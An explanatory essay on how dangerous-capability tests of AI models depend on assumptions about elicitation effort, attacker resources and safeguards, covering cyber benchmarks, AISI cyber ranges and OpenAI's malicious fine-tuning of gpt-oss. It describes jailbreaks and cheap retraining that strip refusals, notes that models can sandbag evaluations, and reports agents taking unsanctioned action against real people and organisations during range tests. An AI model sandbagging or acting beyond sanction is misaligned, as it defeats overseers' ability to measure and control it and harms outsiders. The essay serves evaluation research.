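# Worst-case assumptions in tests of dangerous AI capabilities

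## What these tests measure and why they need assumptions

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a well-protected computer system. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and also during training for their strongest models. Government institutes and outside specialists run them too. The results matter because several companies have promised to add stronger protections to a model, or not release it, if its abilities pass a certain level.

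No evaluator can try every prompt, tool and user, so every test depends on assumptions. The most important are about how hard someone will work to elicit a dangerous capability, what a hostile user can do, and how many protections fail at the same time. Changing any of them can turn a pass into a fail, even if the model hasn't changed.

### From a score to a decision

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, describes the arrangement behind these tests as an if-then commitment. If a model has a given ability, certain protections must be in place, and the developer delays the model until they are. The level of ability that triggers this requirement is called a capability threshold. In Karnofsky's example, the developer of a model that could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction would have to make sure that ordinary customers can't easily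 get that help.

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, OpenAI writes a threat model for each kind of danger, describing who might cause harm, with what skills and resources, and by what route. It then sets thresholds to match. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI will not deploy it until safeguards reduce the risk enough. It reaches the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of danger, in which case safeguards must be in place while the model is still in development. A safeguard is any protection around a model, such as trained refusals, output filters, monitoring, or limits on access. OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, but the company's September announcements still used the 2025 definition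 of Critical for cyberattacks.

In biology, a model reaches the High threshold if it gives a novice, meaning anyone with a basic technical background in the field, meaningful help towards creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. This difference is called uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. A typical test measures something narrower. Specialists write questions about the stages of such a project, including how to fix laboratory problems, and evaluators compare the model's score with a mark that OpenAI fixed in advance. An internal committee then decides that the model has crossed the threshold, that it has not, or that it needs a slower study with human experts or laboratory work.

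Testers use scores on questions as a proxy for uplift because uplift itself is so expensive to measure. Karnofsky suggests keeping in mind what he calls limit evals, the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run. In one of these, a model might have to guide an amateur from start to finish through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. Cheaper tests are useful to the extent that a model that fails them would surely fail the limit eval too.

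Cybersecurity tests can come closer to measuring the harm itself. When OpenAI assessed its model Astra in the summer of 2026, the model scored 100% on a benchmark of attacks on known software flaws. The evaluators worried that those flaws had appeared in Astra's training data, so they built a new set from 20 serious flaws that had come to light more recently in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Experts also tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, where it found unknown flaws and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that, on this evidence, the company placed a model at the Critical threshold for the first time. It had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026)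 reported in August, before OpenAI reached that decision, that the company was already tightening its controls because it could not rule out the Critical level.

### Why a failed attempt proves so little

Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but a failure shows only that the model did not do it on that occasion, with the prompts, tools and time it was given.

The gap between the two can be very wide, because performance depends on elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, lists common techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Evaluators can write prompts that make the model break a task into steps, give it a command line, or generate several answers and keep the best. They can also build a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and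 memory and lets it work in many steps. The Institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would have.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a case from an older generation of models. On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the flaws in one common class of memory error. With a new scaffold from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% of them at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. The original 5% was therefore not an upper limit on what the model could do.

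Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation has drawn out its full capabilities. Failure at some parts of a dangerous task offers little reassurance, because the model might learn the missing parts from material a user supplies during the task. OpenAI likewise treats any single round of elicitation in its own tests as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

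Taken to the letter, this would make every reassuring result worthless, which is too strong. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much a clean result is worth. Suppose a risky model gives a harmful answer to a share p₁ of prompts and an acceptable model to a smaller share p₀. If evaluators try n independent prompts and see no harm at all, the odds that they have the risky model change by a factor of

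((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀))ⁿ

With 520 prompts and rates of 1% and 0.5%, the factor is about 0.07, so the clean result cuts the odds roughly fourteenfold. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is 0.77, and the result barely changes the odds. For even rarer harms, the factor is so close to 1 that the test provides almost no evidence. Catastrophic misuse may well be that rare, though Kaur adds that nobody has measured the rates.

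Kaur proposes better elicitation, which is far more efficient than adding prompts. Suppose a testing campaign would get harm out of a risky model 90% of the time and out of an acceptable one 10% of the time. If one such campaign finds no harm, the odds that the model is risky fall ninefold. A fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 entries to match that at the 0.1% rate. But evaluators can't observe the 90% figure directly. They would have to know how often their methods succeed on models that do have the dangerous ability, and for a new ability there may be no such model to practise on. The value of a clean result therefore depends on an assumption about elicitation. On the narrower question of whether a model is incapable under any elicitation, Kaur's position is close to Barnett and Thiergart's, because when success is rare enough, even a large number of failed attempts proves almost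 nothing.

These tests also assume that the model is trying. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues formally that behavioural tests alone cannot set an upper bound on a model's abilities unless the model cooperates, since a capable model can deliberately underperform (known as sandbagging) and behave exactly as an incapable one would. This is not evidence that any given model has a hidden ability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that gaps in testing create uncertainty but do not prove anything about what the tests missed. An evaluator who treats those gaps as evidence of hidden abilities will judge every model dangerous.

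### Choosing which worst case to test

The missing upper bound matters less for misuse by people, because evaluators only need to find what an attacker could get out of a model, not everything it could ever do. Barnett and Thiergart grant that this is possible in principle, provided that evaluators are better at elicitation than attackers are. Evaluators can probably outdo amateurs, because they can use versions of the model without refusals and train it further on the dangerous task. Barnett and Thiergart are much less sure that evaluators can outdo a state's specialists, and evaluators lose the whole advantage if someone steals the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. Barnett and Thiergart also thought it extremely likely that the evaluations of 2024 missed important routes to harm or drew out too little of what the models could do. A year later, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier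 Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer half marks on this point because the company had committed to intensive elicitation without showing that its effort would match an attacker's.

So the evaluator has to decide what kind of user to assume. A worst case is the most harm that is possible. A realistic worst case is the most harm a specified attacker could do, and an expected case is what will probably happen given the people who use the model. British emergency planners have used realistic worst cases for years. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* describes national risks by their "reasonable worst-case scenarios", the worst plausible form of each, and an earlier edition of the UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* explains that planners choose the scenario after ruling out highly implausible ones.

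A hypothetical model, Larch, illustrates how much the choice matters. Its developer tests it on 100 simulated break-ins. The developer's rules allow release with ordinary safeguards if Larch succeeds fewer than 5 times, require stronger safeguards for 5 to 29 successes, and prohibit release for 30 or more.

To test the worst case, specialists remove Larch's refusals, train it further on attacks, spend months building a scaffold, and give it a very large inference budget (the computation it may spend on a task). They use no filter or monitor. Larch succeeds 60 times and stays unreleased. No test fully measures the worst case, because more preparation might always reveal more capability. Here, another month of work on the scaffold might have produced 80 successes, so 60 is a lower bound.

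Now the developer specifies an attacker: five competent criminals with a publicly available scaffold, $10,000 for computation and a trick that gets past Larch's refusals. They do not have the weights, so they cannot retrain Larch, and the developer's monitoring cuts off some of their attempts. They succeed at 18 of 100 break-ins, so the developer can release Larch with stronger safeguards.

For the expected case, the developer considers everyone who is likely to try. Most of them have little skill and give up after a refusal. Together they succeed once in 100 attempts, so the developer releases Larch as planned.

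That verdict is less certain than it looks. If Larch has ten million users and one in 100,000 makes a serious attempt, there will be 100 attempts and, on average, one successful break-in. Whether one is tolerable depends on how much harm it does. The harms covered by OpenAI's framework start at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so a low success rate is not very reassuring.

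The realistic case has a different weakness because it depends on an accurate description of the attacker. If the criminals get hold of the weights, they can retrain Larch without being monitored, and the result starts to rise from 18 towards 60. OpenAI allows for this by matching the test to the access attackers will have. If the company plans to publish a model's weights, its evaluators should train the model further as part of the test.

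### Ability and the risk of a product

Larch's 60 came from a helpful-only model, a version without trained refusals that evaluators use to measure ability rather than willingness. The evaluators ran it with no filter or monitoring, in effect assuming that every protection had failed at once for the same user.

Testing this way is reasonable because a refusal can hide an ability that a cleverer prompt would bring out. A developer also can't sensibly judge whether a model needs safeguards by testing it with safeguards on. OpenAI therefore uses two separate reports. The Capabilities Report covers what the model can do, and the Safeguards Report covers how harm could occur in the planned release, how well the protections work and how much risk remains.

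A test without safeguards can still underestimate the danger, because an evaluator can switch off every protection and then give the model a clumsy scaffold and only ten minutes. Such a test makes a worst-case assumption about protections but not about effort, and a reader who sees only the words "without safeguards" may take it for a worst case overall. OpenAI tries to avoid this problem by asking for the best available scaffolds and the model's highest settings.

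Such a test measures a model's potential, and the product that customers use may pose much less risk. For example, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of Astra, the company's first model at the Critical level for cyberattacks, two days after the company had given it that rating. OpenAI based its argument for release on the safeguards. It had also noted that Astra's scores on the V8 flaws came from a special level of access for defensive security work and did not describe the default product. In tests with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden cyber requests.

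The two kinds of figure cannot be combined to show that a hostile customer gets 8.5% of Astra's ability. *FUSE* (2026), a proposed framework for measuring dangerous capabilities, explains why. Knowledge alone overstates the risk because a model may refuse to share the hazardous things it knows, while the refusal rate alone understates it because a model that refuses nearly everything may still give real help in its few answers. The scores are in different units, and adding or multiplying them does not produce a measure of risk.

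To estimate risk from a model's potential, a developer needs to know how often an attacker would get past all the protections at once. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes layers of protection arranged so that when one fails, the others can still prevent or limit the harm. A test without safeguards assumes that none of these layers work. This is far too pessimistic if the layers tend to fail separately, but if a single weakness can defeat them all, the test fairly represents the capabilities available to an attacker who exploits it. Further testing of the model's abilities will not show which is true.

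## Cyberattack tests: how much effort is enough

The effect of assumptions about effort on test results is easiest to see in cybersecurity. A program can check whether a break-in worked, so evaluators can repeat the same attack with a bigger budget or better tools and compare the scores. Several groups did this in 2026, and the strongest models' scores were usually still rising when the budget ran out.

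### ExploitGym: one attempt and two hours

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 898 tasks built from real software flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in Chrome's V8 engine and 193 in the core of the Linux operating system. Each task gives an AI agent, meaning a model that works through many steps with tools, a known flaw and an input that triggers it, for instance by crashing the program. The agent must turn these into an attack that runs commands it isn't authorized to run. It proves success by reading a secret it could not otherwise reach, and an AI judge checks that it used the intended flaw rather than an easier one.

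Each model had one attempt at each task and two hours to finish. The companies' filters were off, and so were standard defences such as randomising where a program sits in memory. Wang and colleagues then repeated the tasks where a model had succeeded, with those defences on.

| Model | Solved, defences off (of 898) | Solved again, defences on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
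| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 |

The time limit explains some of the failures. GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36% of tasks and Mythos Preview on 24%. When Wang and colleagues gave Mythos Preview six hours, it kept finding new exploits well past two hours, with no clear plateau. The extra time made almost no difference for Opus 4.6, which had levelled off at about 15 exploits within half an hour. Opus 4.7 spent an average of only 14 minutes on a task, often giving up because it had decided that the flaw was impossible to exploit.

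The scoring rule also affects the results. Mythos Preview read the secret in 226 tasks and GPT-5.5 in 210, but 69 and 90 of those, respectively, didn't count because the agent had got in through some other flaw. This rule is sensible for comparing models on equal terms, but the larger numbers are arguably better for estimating danger, since an attacker doesn't care which flaw works.

The two-hour runs together solved 190 tasks, and adding the six-hour runs brought the total to 239. Nobody knows the maximum, because some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI later reported 33.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol in a longer run, compared with about 13% for GPT-5.5 in the two-hour test. Both the model and the time allowed had changed, so we can't tell from these scores how much each contributed to the increase.

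### The cyber ranges: 100 million tokens

ExploitGym tests one skill. The AI Security Institute (AISI) also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker has to chain many steps together. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from initial access to a company's network to full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. A model may use up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes) on each run.

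In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Opus 4.6, and was still making progress at the token limit. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer snapshot of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer snapshot also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, where the earlier one had failed. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reported that by the summer, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were close to completing the full simulation.

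AISI's *More compute, more capability* points out that no model completed The Last Ones with less than 30 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have recorded no completions. Performance does seem to level off eventually. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that the newer Mythos snapshot levelled off before 100 million tokens, at a high average short of the full 32 steps.

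### What extra effort buys

AISI and the security company Irregular measured the effect of budgets more systematically on shorter hacking exercises. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that models released from November 2025 on could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks went unsolved until the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so the budget needed for further gains grows exponentially.

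The budget also changes how fast AI seems to be advancing. AISI tracks a model's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of human expert time) that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, the estimate rises from about 2 hours to about 14 when the budget goes from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. Longer tasks need more tokens. A job that takes a person a minute needs thousands, an hour's work needs millions and a week's work needs billions. A fixed cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are probably the ones most like a serious attack. AISI deliberately keeps the lower cap so that it can compare models over the years, but someone who wants to rule out a dangerous capability needs the estimate from the larger budget.

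More computation doesn't help on every test. When McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, from 1 million to 10 million tokens, scores rose by about 12 percentage points. On a benchmark of medical conversations, a far bigger increase in the budget raised scores by 0.3 points. AISI suggests that extra tokens are most useful where an agent can check its own work, as it can in hacking by seeing whether an exploit runs. On AISI's 71 hacking exercises, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving at 50 million tokens.

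Extra computation at the time of use can also make up for less training. MIRI, a research institute in California, estimates in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that offsetting a tenfold cut in training takes about 25 times more computation at the time of use. MIRI also found that performance levelled off beyond some number of tokens in every period it examined. Extra tokens therefore probably stop helping at some point in any given setup, but the ExploitGym and AISI results suggest that the usual token budgets had been well below that point for the newest models.

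The effect of a scaffold is harder to measure separately. GPT-4 Turbo's improvement with the Naptime scaffold was unusually easy to attribute because the model stayed the same. In the 2026 tests, AISI and Irregular could not say precisely how much of the gain came from the scaffold rather than the model. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) show in *Frontier Lag* how even modest weaknesses can add up. If nine features of a test setup, such as the prompt, the tools and the scaffold, each preserve 90% of a model's performance and the losses multiply, only 39% remains. They add that the features interact in practice, so one can partly make up for another. Irregular tries several scaffolds and reports the best result. Its *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* still reports low success rates on its hardest set, where the targets are current, widely used systems.

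These tests used the models as their developers supplied them. Anyone who has a model's weights can also raise its score through cheap further training, and the cyber results don't include any gain from this. In biology, AISI reported in October 2026 that removing hazardous data from the training of openly released protein models was effective, but that such further training might undo the effect.

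### What fifty failures leave open

Repetition is another form of effort, and its effect is easy to calculate if the attempts are independent. When each attempt succeeds with chance p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In its first results on The Last Ones, Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 in 10 attempts. At that rate, five attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one complete attack.

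Suppose that a model fails 50 times out of 50. The conventional upper limit on p, at 95% confidence, is the success rate at which 50 straight failures would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05 gives a p of about 5.8%. At that rate, an attacker who makes 100 attempts would have a 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, chance of failing every time, and so a 99.75% chance of succeeding at least once. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but 50 failures aren't enough to show that.

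Matching the attacker's number of attempts isn't enough either. Even if every test attempt fails, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in the same number of attempts could still be as high as 95%, at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that an attacker with 100 attempts has at most a 5% chance of succeeding, an evaluator would need about 5,840 failures in a row. Real tests use far fewer attempts. After ten failures, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 26%. ExploitGym's main runs provide only one failure for each unsolved task, so there it could be as high as 95%.

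Trying again is of little use when the same obstacle stops every attempt. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of Cooling Tower and never reached the industrial controls that the range was meant to test. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a target has no weakness the model can use, and that otherwise each attempt has a 58% chance of success. A single attempt still succeeds 5.8% of the time overall, but the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is only 10%, compared with 99.75% if each attempt had an independent 5.8% chance.

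This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the shared reason may lie in the test, such as a broken tool or a scaffold that loses track of its notes. If there is a 10% chance of a fault that makes every run fail, all 50 runs will fail at least 10% of the time no matter how capable the model is, and further failures with the same setup can never establish any upper limit on p at 95% confidence. The evaluator has to change the setup. In ExploitGym, the other models' two-hour runs solved 33 tasks that Mythos Preview had missed, so a different model can solve tasks that repeated runs of the same model may not.

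McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten short ones at the same total cost, though not on the cyber tasks. The ten short runs raised the success rate from 42% to 61% on a set of expert knowledge questions. On FrontierMath they raised it only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newer models did worse with the short runs. For tasks that need sustained work, such as a network attack, an evaluator may learn less about the model by dividing the budget into many short attempts than by letting a few run to the end.

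### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

The formula above uses a single p, but some prompts are much more likely than others to elicit harmful output. A developer may test a few thousand prompts before release and then receive billions from users. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a method for estimating the risk of harmful output across the larger number.

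They measure each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model produces the harmful behaviour when someone sends that prompt once. If n prompts have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This can be high even if no prompt works reliably. With 10,000 prompts that each work once in 10,000 tries, it is 63%.

Much of the risk often comes from the few most effective prompts, so the method forecasts how effective the best prompt will be as the number of prompts grows. Jones and colleagues take the ten highest success probabilities (p) in their test and fit a straight line relating −log(−log p) to the logarithm of the number of prompts. For example, suppose the best of 100 prompts works once in 9 million tries and the best of 1,000 works once in 3,000. The natural logarithm of the probability has halved, from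 −16 to −8. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in prompts, the best of 10,000 will work about once in 55 tries and the best of 100,000 about once in 7. Testers could therefore use a test in which every attempt failed to predict that a larger set of prompts would include one that works quite often.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models of the time. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. It is better for these forecasts to be too high than too low, but a factor of ten is a wide margin if the result is close to a capability threshold.

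The extrapolation fails if later prompts differ in kind from the tested ones, as they will when attackers learn from their failures and adapt. It can also fail if the test is too small to show how the most extreme prompts behave. The line is fitted to only ten points, so a few odd prompts can change its slope. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, and extending them to billions of prompts assumes that the same pattern continues.

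Applying the method to cyberattacks would take a lot of compute. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one fixed answer directly from the model, without generating any text. There is no obvious way to do this for a 32-step attack, so an evaluator would have to run the attack thousands of times to measure small probabilities. AISI is working on ways to predict the results of runs that use a lot of compute from runs that use less.

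### When to stop

The natural time to stop testing is when results plateau. McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as nearly flat when a tenfold increase in tokens would add less than one percentage point. AISI wants to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether the range of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing. It has also released a tool that keeps testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable.

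But a plateau is specific to the test setup. Opus 4.6 stopped improving after half an hour in ExploitGym, yet it was still improving at 50 million tokens in AISI's hacking exercises. A time limit or poor memory management can also cause a plateau. Although a plateau is good evidence that more of the same effort won't help, it is only weak evidence that no other change would.

Evaluators can also cap spending. At 50 million tokens, AISI's hacking exercises cost about $10 per run on average and always less than $60, but the total grows with the number of tasks and repeats. At $10 each, the 5,840 failures needed in the earlier example would cost $58,400 for a single task. Testing can also put outsiders at risk. In AISI's range tests in 2026, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

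Irregular proposes tracking the cost per success, which is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that worked. This is high when the budget is too small for anything to succeed, falls as successes appear, and rises again when extra tokens go to runs that will fail anyway. Using ExploitGym's estimated costs, it is about $260 for GPT-5.5 and $1,300 for Opus 4.6. The budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible for a criminal who wants the most break-ins for the money. An intelligence service that needs to get into one particular network would keep spending well beyond that, so a test that stops there can miss what such an attacker could do.

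For a realistic worst case, the attacker's budget is the better guide. AISI notes that hostile users differ in skill, expertise and computing resources, and an evaluator can set the number of runs to match. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token range run at about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At that price, the five criminals in the Larch example could afford 117 runs with their $10,000, while AISI usually does ten. With DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker model with openly available weights, a run costs $1.19, so they could afford more than 8,000. The same budget also buys more runs as prices fall, so a limit that was realistic at release may be too low a year later.

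If developers publish the whole curve of performance against effort, they don't have to pick one stopping point for every reader. OpenAI did something like this for GPT-5.6, showing how performance changed with the amount of thinking the model did. A reader worried about amateur attackers can look at the results for low effort, and one worried about states can check whether performance is still rising at the highest effort tested.

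### Attempts against a watched target

Many security specialists would object that nobody gets 100 attempts at a real network. Failed attacks trigger alerts, and defenders then block the intruder and fix the weakness. AISI's ranges have no active defenders, and a model is not penalized for setting off an alarm. In ExploitGym, the agent can ask for the target to be reset.

The objection has a lot of force, and the formula can take it into account. Suppose that each failed attempt has a chance d of ending the whole campaign. The attacker's chance of ever succeeding is then

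p / (p + (1 − p)d)

With p at 5.8% and a 50% chance that each failure ends the campaign, the attacker succeeds about 11% of the time, however many attempts the budget allows. The success rate rises to 38% if one failure in ten ends the campaign, and to 86% if one in a hundred does. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how good the defenders' monitoring is.

How much effort is enough also depends on where the attempts take place. To exploit a flaw in a browser or an operating system, an attacker can download the software, practise on a private copy, as ExploitGym's agents in effect do, and target the victim only once the attack works. Hundreds of failures are then realistic because nobody notices them. An attacker usually can't copy a particular company's network to practise moving through it. But a criminal who doesn't mind which company pays can make one attempt at each of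 100 companies, and being caught by one needn't end the campaign against the rest.

We still have little evidence on how models perform against monitored systems. AISI ran several leading models against a staging copy of its own research platform, which had the same detection systems as the live version, and all of them found weaknesses worth fixing. This doesn't show that they could complete an attack undetected. AISI plans to add monitoring and real-time incident response to its ranges, which would let evaluators measure d instead of guessing it.

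## The gpt-oss release: assuming an attacker who can retrain the model

When an AI developer runs a model on its own computers, it can monitor customers, filter answers and close accounts. It can't do any of this once it publishes the model's weights, because anyone can then download the model and run it in private. Users can also retrain the model to remove its refusals, and the developer can't recall the copies if the release turns out to be a mistake. This matches the case in the Larch example where the criminals get the weights, except that here everyone else can get them too.

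Removing a model's refusals is cheap. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra describes stripping the safeguards from several open-weight models as "pretty trivial and low-cost". *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) estimates that it takes minutes of work and tens of dollars, even for some models that resist thousands of steps of further training. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which had special defences. Every model was vulnerable to at least one kind. After the most effective attack, each model scored above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how fully and convincingly it answers harmful requests, and its score on a general knowledge test had fallen by no more than a tenth. That limit matters because a model that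 agrees to everything but has lost its abilities is of little use to an attacker.

Refusal rates are therefore a poor guide to what people could do with an open-weight model, yet many developers relied on them. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) found no report that Meta had tried tampering with Llama 2 or Llama 3 before publishing them. OpenAI did try tampering with its gpt-oss models before releasing their weights in August 2025.

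### The attacker OpenAI assumed

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the attacker OpenAI had in mind. This person or group has technical skill, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect data on a dangerous subject, and a large computing budget, for example seven figures in dollars. But they can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

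The upper limit makes sense, since anyone who could build such a model would gain little from downloading one. The "worst case" in the title is therefore a realistic one, although it is harsher than realistic in one respect because the evaluators used OpenAI's own best training methods, which few attackers could match.

Wallace and colleagues used a method they call malicious fine-tuning, in which evaluators train a model further to imitate what a hostile actor could do with its weights. They aimed to remove refusals and to raise the model's ability in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI also tests for a third danger, AI that speeds up AI research, but Wallace and colleagues left it out because gpt-oss was far below the threshold and a little more training was unlikely to change that. They worked with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, and did not release the retrained versions.

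### What the retrained model could do

Retraining reduced refusals to nearly 0% while preserving the model's general abilities. It had the largest effect on a set of long questions about biological threats. The released model scored zero on these because it refused to answer, while the retrained model scored above the estimated expert level of 20%. Testing only the released model would have missed this ability.

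OpenAI mainly compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that it had already judged to be below the High threshold in both fields. In biology, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists rarely write down, but did worse on every other internal benchmark. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, helped run four more tests, and on average the two models performed about equally. The retrained gpt-oss still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though OpenAI had added training material for that skill.

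The cybersecurity training achieved little. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Scores on professional-level hacking challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. On five simulated networks, every model scored 0% without hints. Wallace and colleagues report some success with hints, but OpenAI reported in the release's model card that no model solved any of the networks even with hints. The two documents cover slightly different versions of gpt-oss, which may explain the discrepancy.

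Wallace and colleagues also estimated how far persistence could take an attacker. They used the repeated-attempt formula with an adjustment for attempts that tend to fail for the same reason. For k attempts that each succeed with chance p, the share of challenges solved is

1 − (1 − p)ᵐ, where m is k raised to the power α

When α is 1, all the attempts are independent, but when it is 0.5, 100 attempts are equivalent to only 10 independent ones. They estimated from a curve fitted to the model's scores that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set.

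The assumed attacker could easily afford 367 attempts, which would cost under $4,000 at the roughly $10 per run that AISI paid for its own hacking exercises in 2026. Wallace and colleagues expect the need for so many attempts to deter only attackers who must stay hidden on a live system. The failures on the simulated networks are therefore more reassuring than the 367 figure.

### What METR could check

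OpenAI asked three outside parties to review the method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates dangerous capabilities. METR saw an early draft of the paper, details of the training data and transcripts from a trial run on another OpenAI model, o4-mini. It made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17, but the figures in METR's table add up to eight.

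Some of the changes were substantial. An earlier version of ProtocolQA, a test of finding mistakes in published laboratory protocols, had overestimated the models' performance, so OpenAI fixed it and reran every model. OpenAI also added a similar test built from protocols that aren't available online, so a model is much less likely to have seen the answers.

But OpenAI accepted recommendations only if it could carry them out within 14 business days, using data it could obtain. An attacker has no such deadline, and the weights will still be available when better training methods and scaffolds are developed. METR's review is good evidence that OpenAI did the feasible tests properly, but METR was not asked what six months of work on the model might have produced.

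OpenAI turned down three of the recommendations that reviewers had labelled urgent. One was to test an attacker who uses gpt-oss when a closed model refuses to help. OpenAI replied that the test wouldn't reveal much because closed models already answered nearly all of its test questions, most of which are harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones. This is a fair point about the questions, but it means that OpenAI never measured the models together on the tasks where combining them would matter.

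METR's biggest remaining concern was the High threshold. It had asked OpenAI for clear criteria, such as which expert scores a model would have to beat. OpenAI answered that it makes a holistic judgement, and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, which it did not share. Outsiders can therefore examine the test scores but can't check how OpenAI uses them to decide whether a model reaches High. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed its account before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, though a comparison with the confidential draft was removed.

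### From the scores to "below High"

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either field, even after retraining. In biology, much of the case rests on a comparison with o3, which was below High. The retrained gpt-oss was no better than o3 overall. But as METR points out, o3 was close to the threshold. It had beaten the expert level on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. The new protocol test supported OpenAI's conclusion, because o3 and gpt-oss both scored below its expert level of 36.4%. Still, because o3 was so close to the threshold, a modest amount of under-elicitation could change the conclusion.

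The tests may have understated what an attacker could do with the model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and patchy. The cybersecurity set, for example, had many cryptography puzzles but no previously unknown flaws in real software. Their scaffolds were basic. They also didn't try adding back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, which might have taught the model more than practice on tasks could.

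The model misjudged time limits in the hacking tests, mishandled its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon. These failures are also a bit worrying, because a better scaffold can sometimes fix such problems, as Naptime did for GPT-4 Turbo. But Wallace and colleagues tried other forms of elicitation, including having the model propose several next steps and choose the best. None added more than four percentage points, which makes it less likely that they missed a big gain.

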